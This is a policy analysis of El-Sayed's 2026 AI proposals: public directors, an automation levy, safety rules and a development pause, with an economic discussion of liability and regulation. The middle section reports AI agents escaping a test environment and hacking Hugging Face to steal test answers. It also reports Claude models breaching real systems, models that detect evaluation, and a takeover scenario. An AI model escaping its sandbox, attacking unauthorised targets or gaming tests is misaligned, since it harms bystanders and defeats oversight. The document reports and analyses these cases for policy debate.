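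### Norway, the utilities and the Federal Reserve

El-Sayed offers three precedents for public directors, but the first is wrong. The campaign writes that Norway "holds board seats in Equinor", the energy company. Norway owns 67% of Equinor's shares, but according to Equinor's *2025 Board statement on corporate governance*, the state "does not appoint members to Equinor's board of directors".

The state's influence over Equinor is indirect. Under the articles of association that Equinor (2026) adopted in May, shareholders elect 12 of the 18 members of the corporate assembly, and employees elect the other six. The assembly elects a board of nine to eleven directors. In June, it re-elected Anne Drinkwater as the board's deputy chair, according to Equinor. A four-member committee recommends candidates, and the state has named one of its members.

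Each share carries one vote, and holders of about 85% of the shares took part in the 2025 annual meeting. The state therefore had about 78% of the votes there, enough to choose who filled the shareholders' 12 places in the assembly. El-Sayed is right that Norway has more than a financial stake, even though it has no seats of its own.

Norway uses this power sparingly, however. The Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised* commits ministers to raising concerns with a company's managers without giving them orders. Directors must serve the company and all its shareholders. If a company does badly for a long time, the state may vote to replace the board. Equinor is good evidence that private investors will put money into a company that the state could control, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if the state's directors regularly put other goals ahead of profit.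 Norway's control also comes from owning two-thirds of the company, whereas El-Sayed would take a majority of board seats regardless of who owned the shares.

State utility commissions, El-Sayed's second example, regulate companies from the outside. Michigan's commission set conditions on DTE's contracts for the Saline data center, but DTE kept its own board and managers. A commission can refuse what a company proposes, which is closer to the veto of Sanders's five directors than to the majority El-Sayed wants.

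The Federal Reserve example is closer. Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks has nine directors, and federal law divides them into three classes, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Directors of Federal Reserve Banks; Reserve Agents and Assistants* (2022) sets out:

| Class | Seats | Whom they represent | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | The member banks | The member banks |
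| B | 3 | The public | The member banks |
| C | 3 | The public | The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington |

Six of the nine directors represent the public, which resembles the majority in El-Sayed's plan, but the banks choose six of the nine and a public body chooses only three. El-Sayed says the public-interest directors operate independently of the banks, and the law does bar Class B and C directors from working for one. It also bars Class C directors from owning bank stock.

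Congress could still borrow some of these rules. Members of Congress may not serve as directors of a Reserve Bank, which would be a sensible safeguard for AI companies too. The law also sorts member banks into three groups by size for elections, so that the biggest banks can't choose every director. But Reserve Banks don't compete to launch products, and the Board of Governors supervises them. None of El-Sayed's precedents is a private, competitive company in which officials or voters directly choose most of the board.

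### Objections to public boards

Politicians could use the boards for purposes that have nothing to do with AI safety. The American Action Forum makes this objection to Sanders's bill, predicting that suppliers would try to win AI contracts through friends in the White House instead of by making better products. It also expects private directors to change their votes for fear of government retaliation. Both problems would be worse with six public directors, who wouldn't need anyone else's vote. El-Sayed's remarks give the objection some support. According to Le Mahieu, he said on the June podcast that the government should be able to "shut down" AI companies that ignored conditions such as using union labor. Reasonable people can support these conditions, which he set for data centers, but they have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

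El-Sayed would reply that unelected people already make these decisions. His plan quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making them. But in November Amodei acknowledged that "no one" had elected him and still argued against letting voters decide AI's future, according to *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026). Politics has also already entered boardrooms. The Trump administration has bought into more than a dozen companies, by the American Action Forum's count. Public directors with fixed terms and published votes could be more accountable than officials who make private deals with chief executives. El-Sayed's plan includes neither fixed terms nor published votes, so he would need to add them.

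Investors might also stop funding frontier AI if they could not choose who runs it. They do often accept a minority of the votes. People buy Meta's stock, for example, even though Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through special shares. But they expect Zuckerberg to want profits too. Public directors would sometimes have to turn profits down, and investors would pay less for the shares to make up for that risk.

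Norway had this problem with its own state-owned companies. Its government acknowledges that some of them postponed or dropped necessary restructuring and lost value. From the late 1990s it made its ownership more professional, after what it calls "costly lessons". El-Sayed might accept lower investment in exchange for a slower and safer industry. That would be reasonable if all the leading companies slowed down together, but his public directors would not sit on the boards of DeepSeek or Moonshot in China.

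The most worrying objection is that a government could misuse the AI systems themselves. Six directors loyal to a president could order a company to build tools for tracking the president's critics and dismiss a chief executive who refused. El-Sayed's plan would outlaw mass political surveillance and the use of AI against dissent. Courts could enforce those bans, but prosecutors answer to the same president, and outsiders might never learn of such an order.

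Public control would also weaken the agency that El-Sayed wants to test frontier models. If a company's public directors had approved a release, the agency's officials would have to tell other public officials that they were wrong, perhaps reducing the public's dividend. A private board at least has no power over the agency that tests its company's models. An independent agency combined with a required board vote looks safer than a public majority for preventing dangerous releases, since it would let the government block a release without also letting it direct the technology.

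### The automation levy

El-Sayed's addition to Sanders's economic program is an automation levy, a "per-worker-equivalent tax on AI-driven automation". In effect, a company would pay for each worker whose job AI does. The money would fund free education, apprenticeships, longer and higher unemployment benefits, loans for local businesses, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a job that pays less. El-Sayed does not say how long the insurance would last. In the campaign's plan, the levy pays for these programs and the Sanders fund pays for the dividend, although The New Republic reports that the fund would finance the programs.

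The difficulty is counting worker equivalents. Imagine an insurer whose 100 clerks each process 20 claims a day, or 2,000 in total. It buys an AI system and keeps 40 clerks, who process 800 claims a day. The AI processes another 5,200, because the insurer has cut its prices and attracted more customers. At a made-up rate of $5,000 per worker equivalent, the insurer's tax depends on the method:

| What the government counts | Worker equivalents | Yearly tax |
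|---|---|---|
| Jobs the insurer cut | 60 | $300,000 |
| Clerks it would take to do the AI's work | 260 | $1.3 million |

Counting lost jobs seems fairer, but a new insurer that opened with 40 clerks and the same AI system would pay nothing. Officials would also have to work out which jobs a company cut because of AI and which because of a recession. Counting the AI's work would treat both insurers alike, but it would tax a lot of work that no company would have hired people to do. Officials would also need to estimate how fast people could do every task, including tasks that people no longer do.

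McMorrow's token tax avoids this problem because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. But tokens have little to do with jobs. A student who chats with a model all night may use more tokens than a program that replaces a clerk. El-Sayed's levy taxes the right thing, but nobody can estimate how much it would raise until he defines a worker equivalent.

### The safety rules

The safety proposals begin with interpretability standards, which would require companies to explain why a model gives the answers it does. Researchers can trace only some of a model's internal calculations, so a strict standard could keep every frontier model off the market. A loose one could let companies submit the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be false. Independent testers would also check each model for deception, manipulation and coercion before release by trying to make it misbehave,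 a method called adversarial testing or "red-teaming".

El-Sayed proposes that an agency like the FDA evaluate frontier models before release, and he calls the agency independent. The existing federal testing center shows why independence matters. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), by late November the administration had renamed the center twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it was still part of the Commerce Department. A commerce secretary, whose job is to promote American business, has reasons to want a quick approval.

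Companies would have to test their models for biological weapons risks in coordination with federal health and emergency agencies. They would report harms to regulators, much as drug companies report side effects.

Another rule covers AI that speeds up its own development. A model that helps build other models would need the same safety review as the models it produces, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would face limits on creating more agents. The rule would cover systems that a company uses internally and never sells, which a check before release would miss. Those systems have become more important since June. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. By autumn El-Sayed wanted to ban recursive self-improvement altogether.

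Sellers of advanced chips would have to check who their customers are, as banks do, and the government would be able to trace the chips, which El-Sayed compares to nuclear centrifuges. It's unclear whether the checks would also cover customers who rent computing power over the internet. If they covered only sales, customers could easily avoid them by renting.

He would ban AI from denying medical care, firing weapons autonomously, conducting surveillance without a warrant, replacing human oversight in life-or-death decisions, or deciding whom to hire or fire. The bans need to define what counts as a decision. If software rejects 300 job applicants and a manager approves the whole list in a minute, a human has technically made the decision. A useful law would require the manager to review each case and have the power to overrule the software. Separate rules would require labels on political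 ads made with AI and ban deceptive AI-made political media. That ban would probably face a free speech challenge.

El-Sayed wants the United States to return to the international talks on AI safety that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. He would seek to ban lethal autonomous weapons and keep AI out of nuclear command. He would also seek a treaty covering AI systems above a set amount of computing power, with authority to pause dangerous development. As of June, countries had yet to negotiate such a treaty, and he had not called for American companies to stop development.

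## July to 12 September 2026: security breaches, a resignation and the call for a pause

El-Sayed's June plan would have let AI companies keep operating while the public owned half of them, chose most of their directors and tested their models. On 9 September he said the plan no longer went far enough and backed a pause on training and releasing frontier AI until companies meet set conditions. The day before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. Earlier that summer, two leading AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

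### The Hugging Face breach

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. On 16 July it announced that a swarm of AI agents, working without human direction, had spent a weekend inside part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

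On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach ran on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it meant to keep isolated. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

OpenAI's explanation is that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its products from helping with attacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The missing safeguards help explain why the models hacked at all, but not why they attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI accepted that it needed better monitoring and alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what people want.

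The known damage was small. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the breach did not affect the company's customer data. On 28 July the company added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI shut the prototype down and asked METR and Redwood Research, both outside research groups, to assess how the models had behaved. Two independent research firms published their findings alongside OpenAI's on 26 August, but OpenAI still had not disclosed everything, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

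OpenAI did not connect its own test to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The delay is a good argument for putting outside inspectors inside the labs. It is a weaker argument for the agency in El-Sayed's June plan, which would evaluate models before release, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Only his separate rule for AI that helps build other AI might have covered the prototype.

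In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it reported a fourth case in September. It first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, then put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026).

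Both companies paused some of their testing. OpenAI also paused its model training for a time, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Most of them had not yet asked for a slowdown. Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

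### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of irresponsibly racing to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks) that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who play this down to the press admit their fear in private.

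Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they are under, not fake. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He concluded that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he wanted governments, including those of the United States and China, to coordinate a slowdown.

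In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now detect when researchers are testing them, which makes good results harder to trust. He was well placed to describe his colleagues' beliefs and the pressure on them, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct.

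Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so it is hard to accuse him of exaggerating the danger to make the company's products seem powerful, as critics often accuse AI companies of doing. He did still own shares in OpenAI.

By 10 September the little-known researcher's post had more than 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS News Hour (*AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*, 2026) that the post drew wide attention because Coxon was quitting the industry and models had just been hacking other companies. According to Hall, Coxon said the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak.

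Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the federal center that tests AI models, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

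### "More than 10%"

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote the reply that drew the most attention. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and might not be heading toward one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints the post and calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

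Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI, like Hubinger's, rest on judgment about a chain of future events because there are no past cases to count. On PBS, Ramkumar described the scenario that worries researchers most. In this scenario, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle called recursive self-improvement. Those systems learn to reject human commands, gain control of things like drones or robots, and conclude that they don't need people.

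Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the first step a 60% chance, the second 50% if the first happens, and everything after that 40%. The overall chance is then 12%. A less worried colleague who chooses 40%, 30% and 20% gets 2.4%, a fifth as much. No experiment available today could settle which of them is right. Humanity's survival to 2036 may not settle it either, since both thought that was the most likely outcome.

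Even very worried experts disagree about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%. If the risk Hubinger estimates for one decade stayed the same in each decade, it would exceed 27% over three.

Agreement within Anthropic adds little confirmation, because its researchers see the same evidence and the company attracts people who already worry about AI, although they also see models that the public has not seen. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and this deserves more weight than his percentage because it concerns his own job. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the chance of extinction would be 1%, a far higher risk than anyone would accept from a new aircraft.

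The estimate can't show whether a pause would reduce the danger. That depends on what developers would do with the time and whether those in other countries would stop too.

### Replies and dissent

Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about the resignation. Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

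The Trump administration was less receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", Constantin reports. The Treasury held that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping its industry's rules to suit itself. His complaint applies better to people who still work there than to Coxon, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But telling future investors that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product would be unlikely to raise the share price.

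In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalls an earlier prediction by a former OpenAI engineer, who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a weaker reason to dismiss the concern in 2026, when AI was already doing a growing share of the work of building new models.

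Some security specialists read the summer's incidents differently from Coxon. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents "have generally been security incidents". He argued that if the immediate problem is agents getting into systems they should not touch, better security may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and said that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, warning that 10,000 agents working together will eventually "figure out a way" past existing defenses.

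Dinaburg and Coxon could agree on nearly everything that happened in July. Stronger defenses would have protected Hugging Face, and Coxon fears later systems that could get past such defenses.

### El-Sayed backs a pause

On Wednesday 9 September El-Sayed posted a video explaining who Coxon was and why he had quit. He said that the plan from June no longer went far enough and that he now supported a pause. "Enough is enough", he said, in remarks that Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) quotes at length. He warned that a race against China, or among companies, could "inadvertently create products that slip human control".

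He tied this to his older complaint about the few and the many. He said the risk should not be left to the richest corporations, because greed drives their decisions "rather than our well-being". He also told the Washington Sun that the country was at a "break glass moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers' existential warning in call for AI pause*.

El-Sayed's ally Sanders had already called for a pause in August. At the start of September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders had also supported public ownership before El-Sayed took up that position in June.

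Coxon's post contained little new technical evidence, and the Hugging Face breach was already about two months old. But if El-Sayed believed the post, he had good reason to want something faster than his June plan. Congress would have to create the public seats on company boards, and officials or voters would then have to fill them, which could take years. The plan also did little about the race Coxon described, because each board could slow down only its own company. A pause written into law would stop every American company at once.

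Two days later El-Sayed held a town hall with students at Michigan State University in East Lansing. He said students wanted restrictions on the "existential risk" of AI. Roth reported that he again proposed utility-style regulation, partial public ownership and public directors. He had therefore kept the June proposals and added a pause. This makes sense if the pause comes first and regulators and public directors decide what happens afterward. But the comparison with utilities fits a pause badly. States regulate power companies closely because customers can't do without electricity, and a utility commission's job is to keep the service running.

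### Amodei's essay and Altman's response

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive himself called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei concedes that the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like Hubinger's percentage, this is one informed person's forecast.

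The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need governments' help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
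3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei used to see little point in slowing down. He writes that when others proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he argues, they had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He thus explains how developers would use the time, which anyone calling for a pause needs to do. Yet he rules out a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

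Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, which was the only specific commitment in his reply. Reece (2026) quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers.

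What Amodei proposed and Altman partly accepted differs from a pause that a government imposes:

| | Pacing, as Amodei proposes it | A government-imposed pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | Continues, with more time for safety work | Stops |
| Who sets the speed | Companies, by agreement and with governments' help | The government, for every company at once |
| What lets work go ahead | Companies take "adequate time" and outside evaluators confirm it | Companies meet the conditions in the law |
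| If a company breaks the rules | Evaluators can report it | Courts can punish it |

Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, a model that El-Sayed had also suggested in June. But bank supervisors have legal powers. METR would have only the access that Anthropic chose to give it, unless governments made the arrangement compulsory, as Amodei wants them to do for the other companies. If evaluators had been inside OpenAI in July, they might have connected the test to the break-in sooner, but they could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

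Berkowitz doubts that companies will restrain themselves with so much money at stake, especially when they can't be sure that competitors will do the same. There was some evidence that they could, since OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. However, OpenAI made that decision on its own and could reverse it without outside approval.

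The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suspected a commercial motive, writing that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their "commercial advantage" gives this suspicion some support. Hugging Face's experience is also a reason to be careful about restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. When its staff tried to analyze the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff used an open model instead.

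After the essay appeared, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block any that prove unsafe. Amodei had argued in June for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic's position on testing was close to El-Sayed's June plan for an FDA-style agency. But Heck's law would let a company keep training until officials found a problem with a particular model, while a pause would require the company to stop first and then show that it was safe to continue.

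## 13 September 2026: the CBS interview and its argument

The morning after Amodei called for a slowdown, El-Sayed appeared on "Face the Nation", CBS's Sunday political interview program. Weijia Jiang moderated in place of the usual host, Margaret Brennan. She told viewers that as the election campaign picked up that week, "so did America's anxiety over A.I.", according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026).

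El-Sayed joined from Ann Arbor. Jiang told him she wanted to ask about AI but turned first to the Republican convention, where Trump, Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and El-Sayed's opponent Mike Rogers had mentioned him (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

El-Sayed said there were "a lot of real risks" with AI and warned of the "pace of technological development outpacing the pace of safety", CBS News reported. He had made the point less clearly when he backed a pause on 9 September. Common Dreams quoted him as wanting to make sure that development "isn't outpacing the pace of risk".

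CBS News took its headline from a sentence in which El-Sayed began, "We collectively have to decide that we need public oversight". He then said the purpose of oversight is to keep AI from serving "the interests of a few against the well-being of a many".

El-Sayed complained that AI is advancing faster than the means of making it safe, and that companies are building it for the wrong people. A safety inspector could address the pace of development, but not who benefits from it.

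### A Republican governor on the same program

Jiang also interviewed Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, and told him Johnson had said that morning that people didn't need to panic and that Congress should resist imposing a moratorium. Cox wanted the federal government to play "a much bigger role than the role that they're actually playing", and joked that not acting is "kind of all they do" in Congress. According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview, he also called the Hugging Face breach very concerning, said the people who know most about AI are the most worried, and said he was embarrassed by Congress's response.

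Cox did not want a moratorium either. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Губернатор Юти Кокс закликав Конгрес США активніше обговорювати ризики ШІ* (2026), he thought the likelihood of an existential-scale event was rising faster than people had expected. But he wanted officials and technology companies to work on protections together, and he conceded that government doesn't always respond well to new technology.

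The next day Cox called on Congress to set guardrails for advanced models, KSL reported in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He asked for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to Gehrke (2026) in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. Other governors from both parties also urged Washington to act. Cox's two measures would help officials learn about a dangerous model, but wouldn't by themselves give anyone the power to stop its release. He and El-Sayed agreed that companies should not be the only ones who know what their models do, but disagreed about how far the government should go in acting on that information.

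### The argument in four premises

El-Sayed's sentence about the few and the many compresses a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. A few companies decide how to build frontier AI.
2. Those companies have incentives that differ from the public's interest.
3. When AI goes wrong, the harm can fall on anyone.
4. A public body could correct this.

The claim that a few companies make the decisions is plausible. Three American developers have a clear lead, and Amodei, who runs one of them, has said he is uncomfortable with so few companies deciding. They don't have complete freedom, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. But no law requires them to ask anyone before they start training a model.

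The Hugging Face breach shows how AI can harm outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no contract that shifted the risk. Bystanders can't avoid a product's risks by refusing to buy it, as customers can. This is the usual economic reason for regulating pollution, and it applies to AI whether or not one believes it could cause human extinction.

The other two premises need more support. Most companies try not to hurt people, if only because lawsuits are expensive, so it isn't obvious that AI companies would take risks that the public would refuse. Even if they would, a public body might not do any better.

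### When a disaster costs more than the company is worth

To use invented numbers, suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, perhaps by disabling power grids and payment systems for weeks. Courts would hold the company responsible for all of the harm, but they couldn't collect more than the company has.

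| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the release | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected result | $40 billion worse off | $5 billion better off |

The company therefore gains by releasing a model that society would be better off without. This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest, because its owners cannot lose the other $4.5 trillion.

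Let G be the earnings, p the chance of disaster, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society gains from a release only if G > p × H, while the company gains if G > p × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. With the numbers above, society should accept up to a 0.2% chance of disaster, but the company gains at any chance up to 2%.

The same gap affects spending on safety. If a $4 billion testing program would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would save society an expected $25 billion. It would save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company would skip it.

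Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a legal term for defendants who can't pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people and companies who can't pay for all the harm they might do will take too little care and do too many dangerous things. Judson Boomhower found evidence of it in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. After the state began to require a form of insurance that made it harder for producers to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy, small producers did much less environmental damage, and most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better records.

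Large companies can have the same problem after a big enough accident. Japanese law made TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. TEPCO could not have survived paying that, and the government had already taken control of it in 2012 to keep it in business.

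Shavell also compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits cost little to run because courts act only after an accident, and they work better when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Rules work better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape being sued. Both reasons for rules apply to frontier AI. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward, and a victim who can't identify the culprit can't sue. But Shavell's main reason for lawsuits also applies, since AI developers know far more about their models than officials do.

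The result depends heavily on how much the company has to lose. In the example, OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth about $1 trillion that summer, would face an expected loss of $10 billion and would only break even on the release. One of El-Sayed's own proposals would make this problem worse. The June plan would require Google to turn DeepMind, which belongs to a company worth several trillion dollars, into a separate company with much less to lose from a disaster.

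The table leaves out two influences on how careful executives are. They care about more than the share price, and an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill them too, so they have other reasons to be careful. But competition makes them less careful. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a company that holds back gives up $10 billion and may prevent very little harm. Coxon described this pressure when he resigned.

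A more awkward omission for El-Sayed is that companies also ignore most of the good they do. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. If that held for the model in the example, $10 billion of earnings would mean about $450 billion of total benefits, and society should want the release even at a 1% chance of disaster. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of American business and may not fit a single AI model, but it shows that an overseer who counted only the harms would block some releases that people would be glad to have. The example shows that companies will sometimes make the wrong decision, but not how often.

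### Whether a public body would do better

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulators normally end up serving the industry they regulate, because a favorable rule is worth a lot to a company and costs each voter too little to notice. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes for American airlines from 1938 to 1978 and didn't let in one new major airline in that time. An AI agency could be captured in a similar way and protect today's leading companies by requiring tests that only they could afford, which critics of Anthropic suspect it wants.

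Capture can also make an industry more dangerous. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent one, which in 2024 refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it. So capture isn't inevitable, and a regulator's place in government matters. Congress could apply that lesson by moving the federal center that tests AI models out of the Commerce Department.

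Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, at salaries the government can't match. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar shortage of experts and lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying new planes. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about new flight control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

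Aviation is also the best evidence that oversight can work despite the shortage. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Inspectors can judge whether a plane or a language model has been properly tested by its maker without being able to build one themselves. Some of the necessary experts already work outside the companies, at groups such as METR.

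El-Sayed suggested in June that AI oversight could copy bank supervision, but supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. El-Sayed would need to improve on this record, for instance by giving AI companies a deadline for fixing each problem and stopping the work if they miss it.

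The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and 19 years in one case. Several generations of AI models are released and replaced in that time, and Congress has to pass a law before an agency can begin. Three days after the CBS interview, Congress was still unsure how to intervene, or whether to, according to Mondeaux's *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026).

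An agency can act much faster if it already has the power to give orders. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes of that type the next day without needing a new rule. Congress could deal with slow rule-making by writing general duties into law, such as reporting escapes and fixing their causes, and letting the agency apply them to each model.

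Officials can also be too slow to approve products. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and it never went on sale in the United States. Congress responded by passing a law that required more proof from drug companies. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have disputed the size of that effect, but agencies do have a bias toward delay, because approving a dangerous product draws much more public attention than delaying a good one.

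A government that can stop a company from selling its product can use that power to punish the company. American television stations, for example, need federal licenses. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Richard Nixon told aides that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television stations' licenses. Groups that included allies of Nixon later challenged the licenses of its two Florida stations. The Post kept them, but only after an expensive legal fight. An AI agency could put similar pressure on a company whose chatbot gave answers the president disliked.

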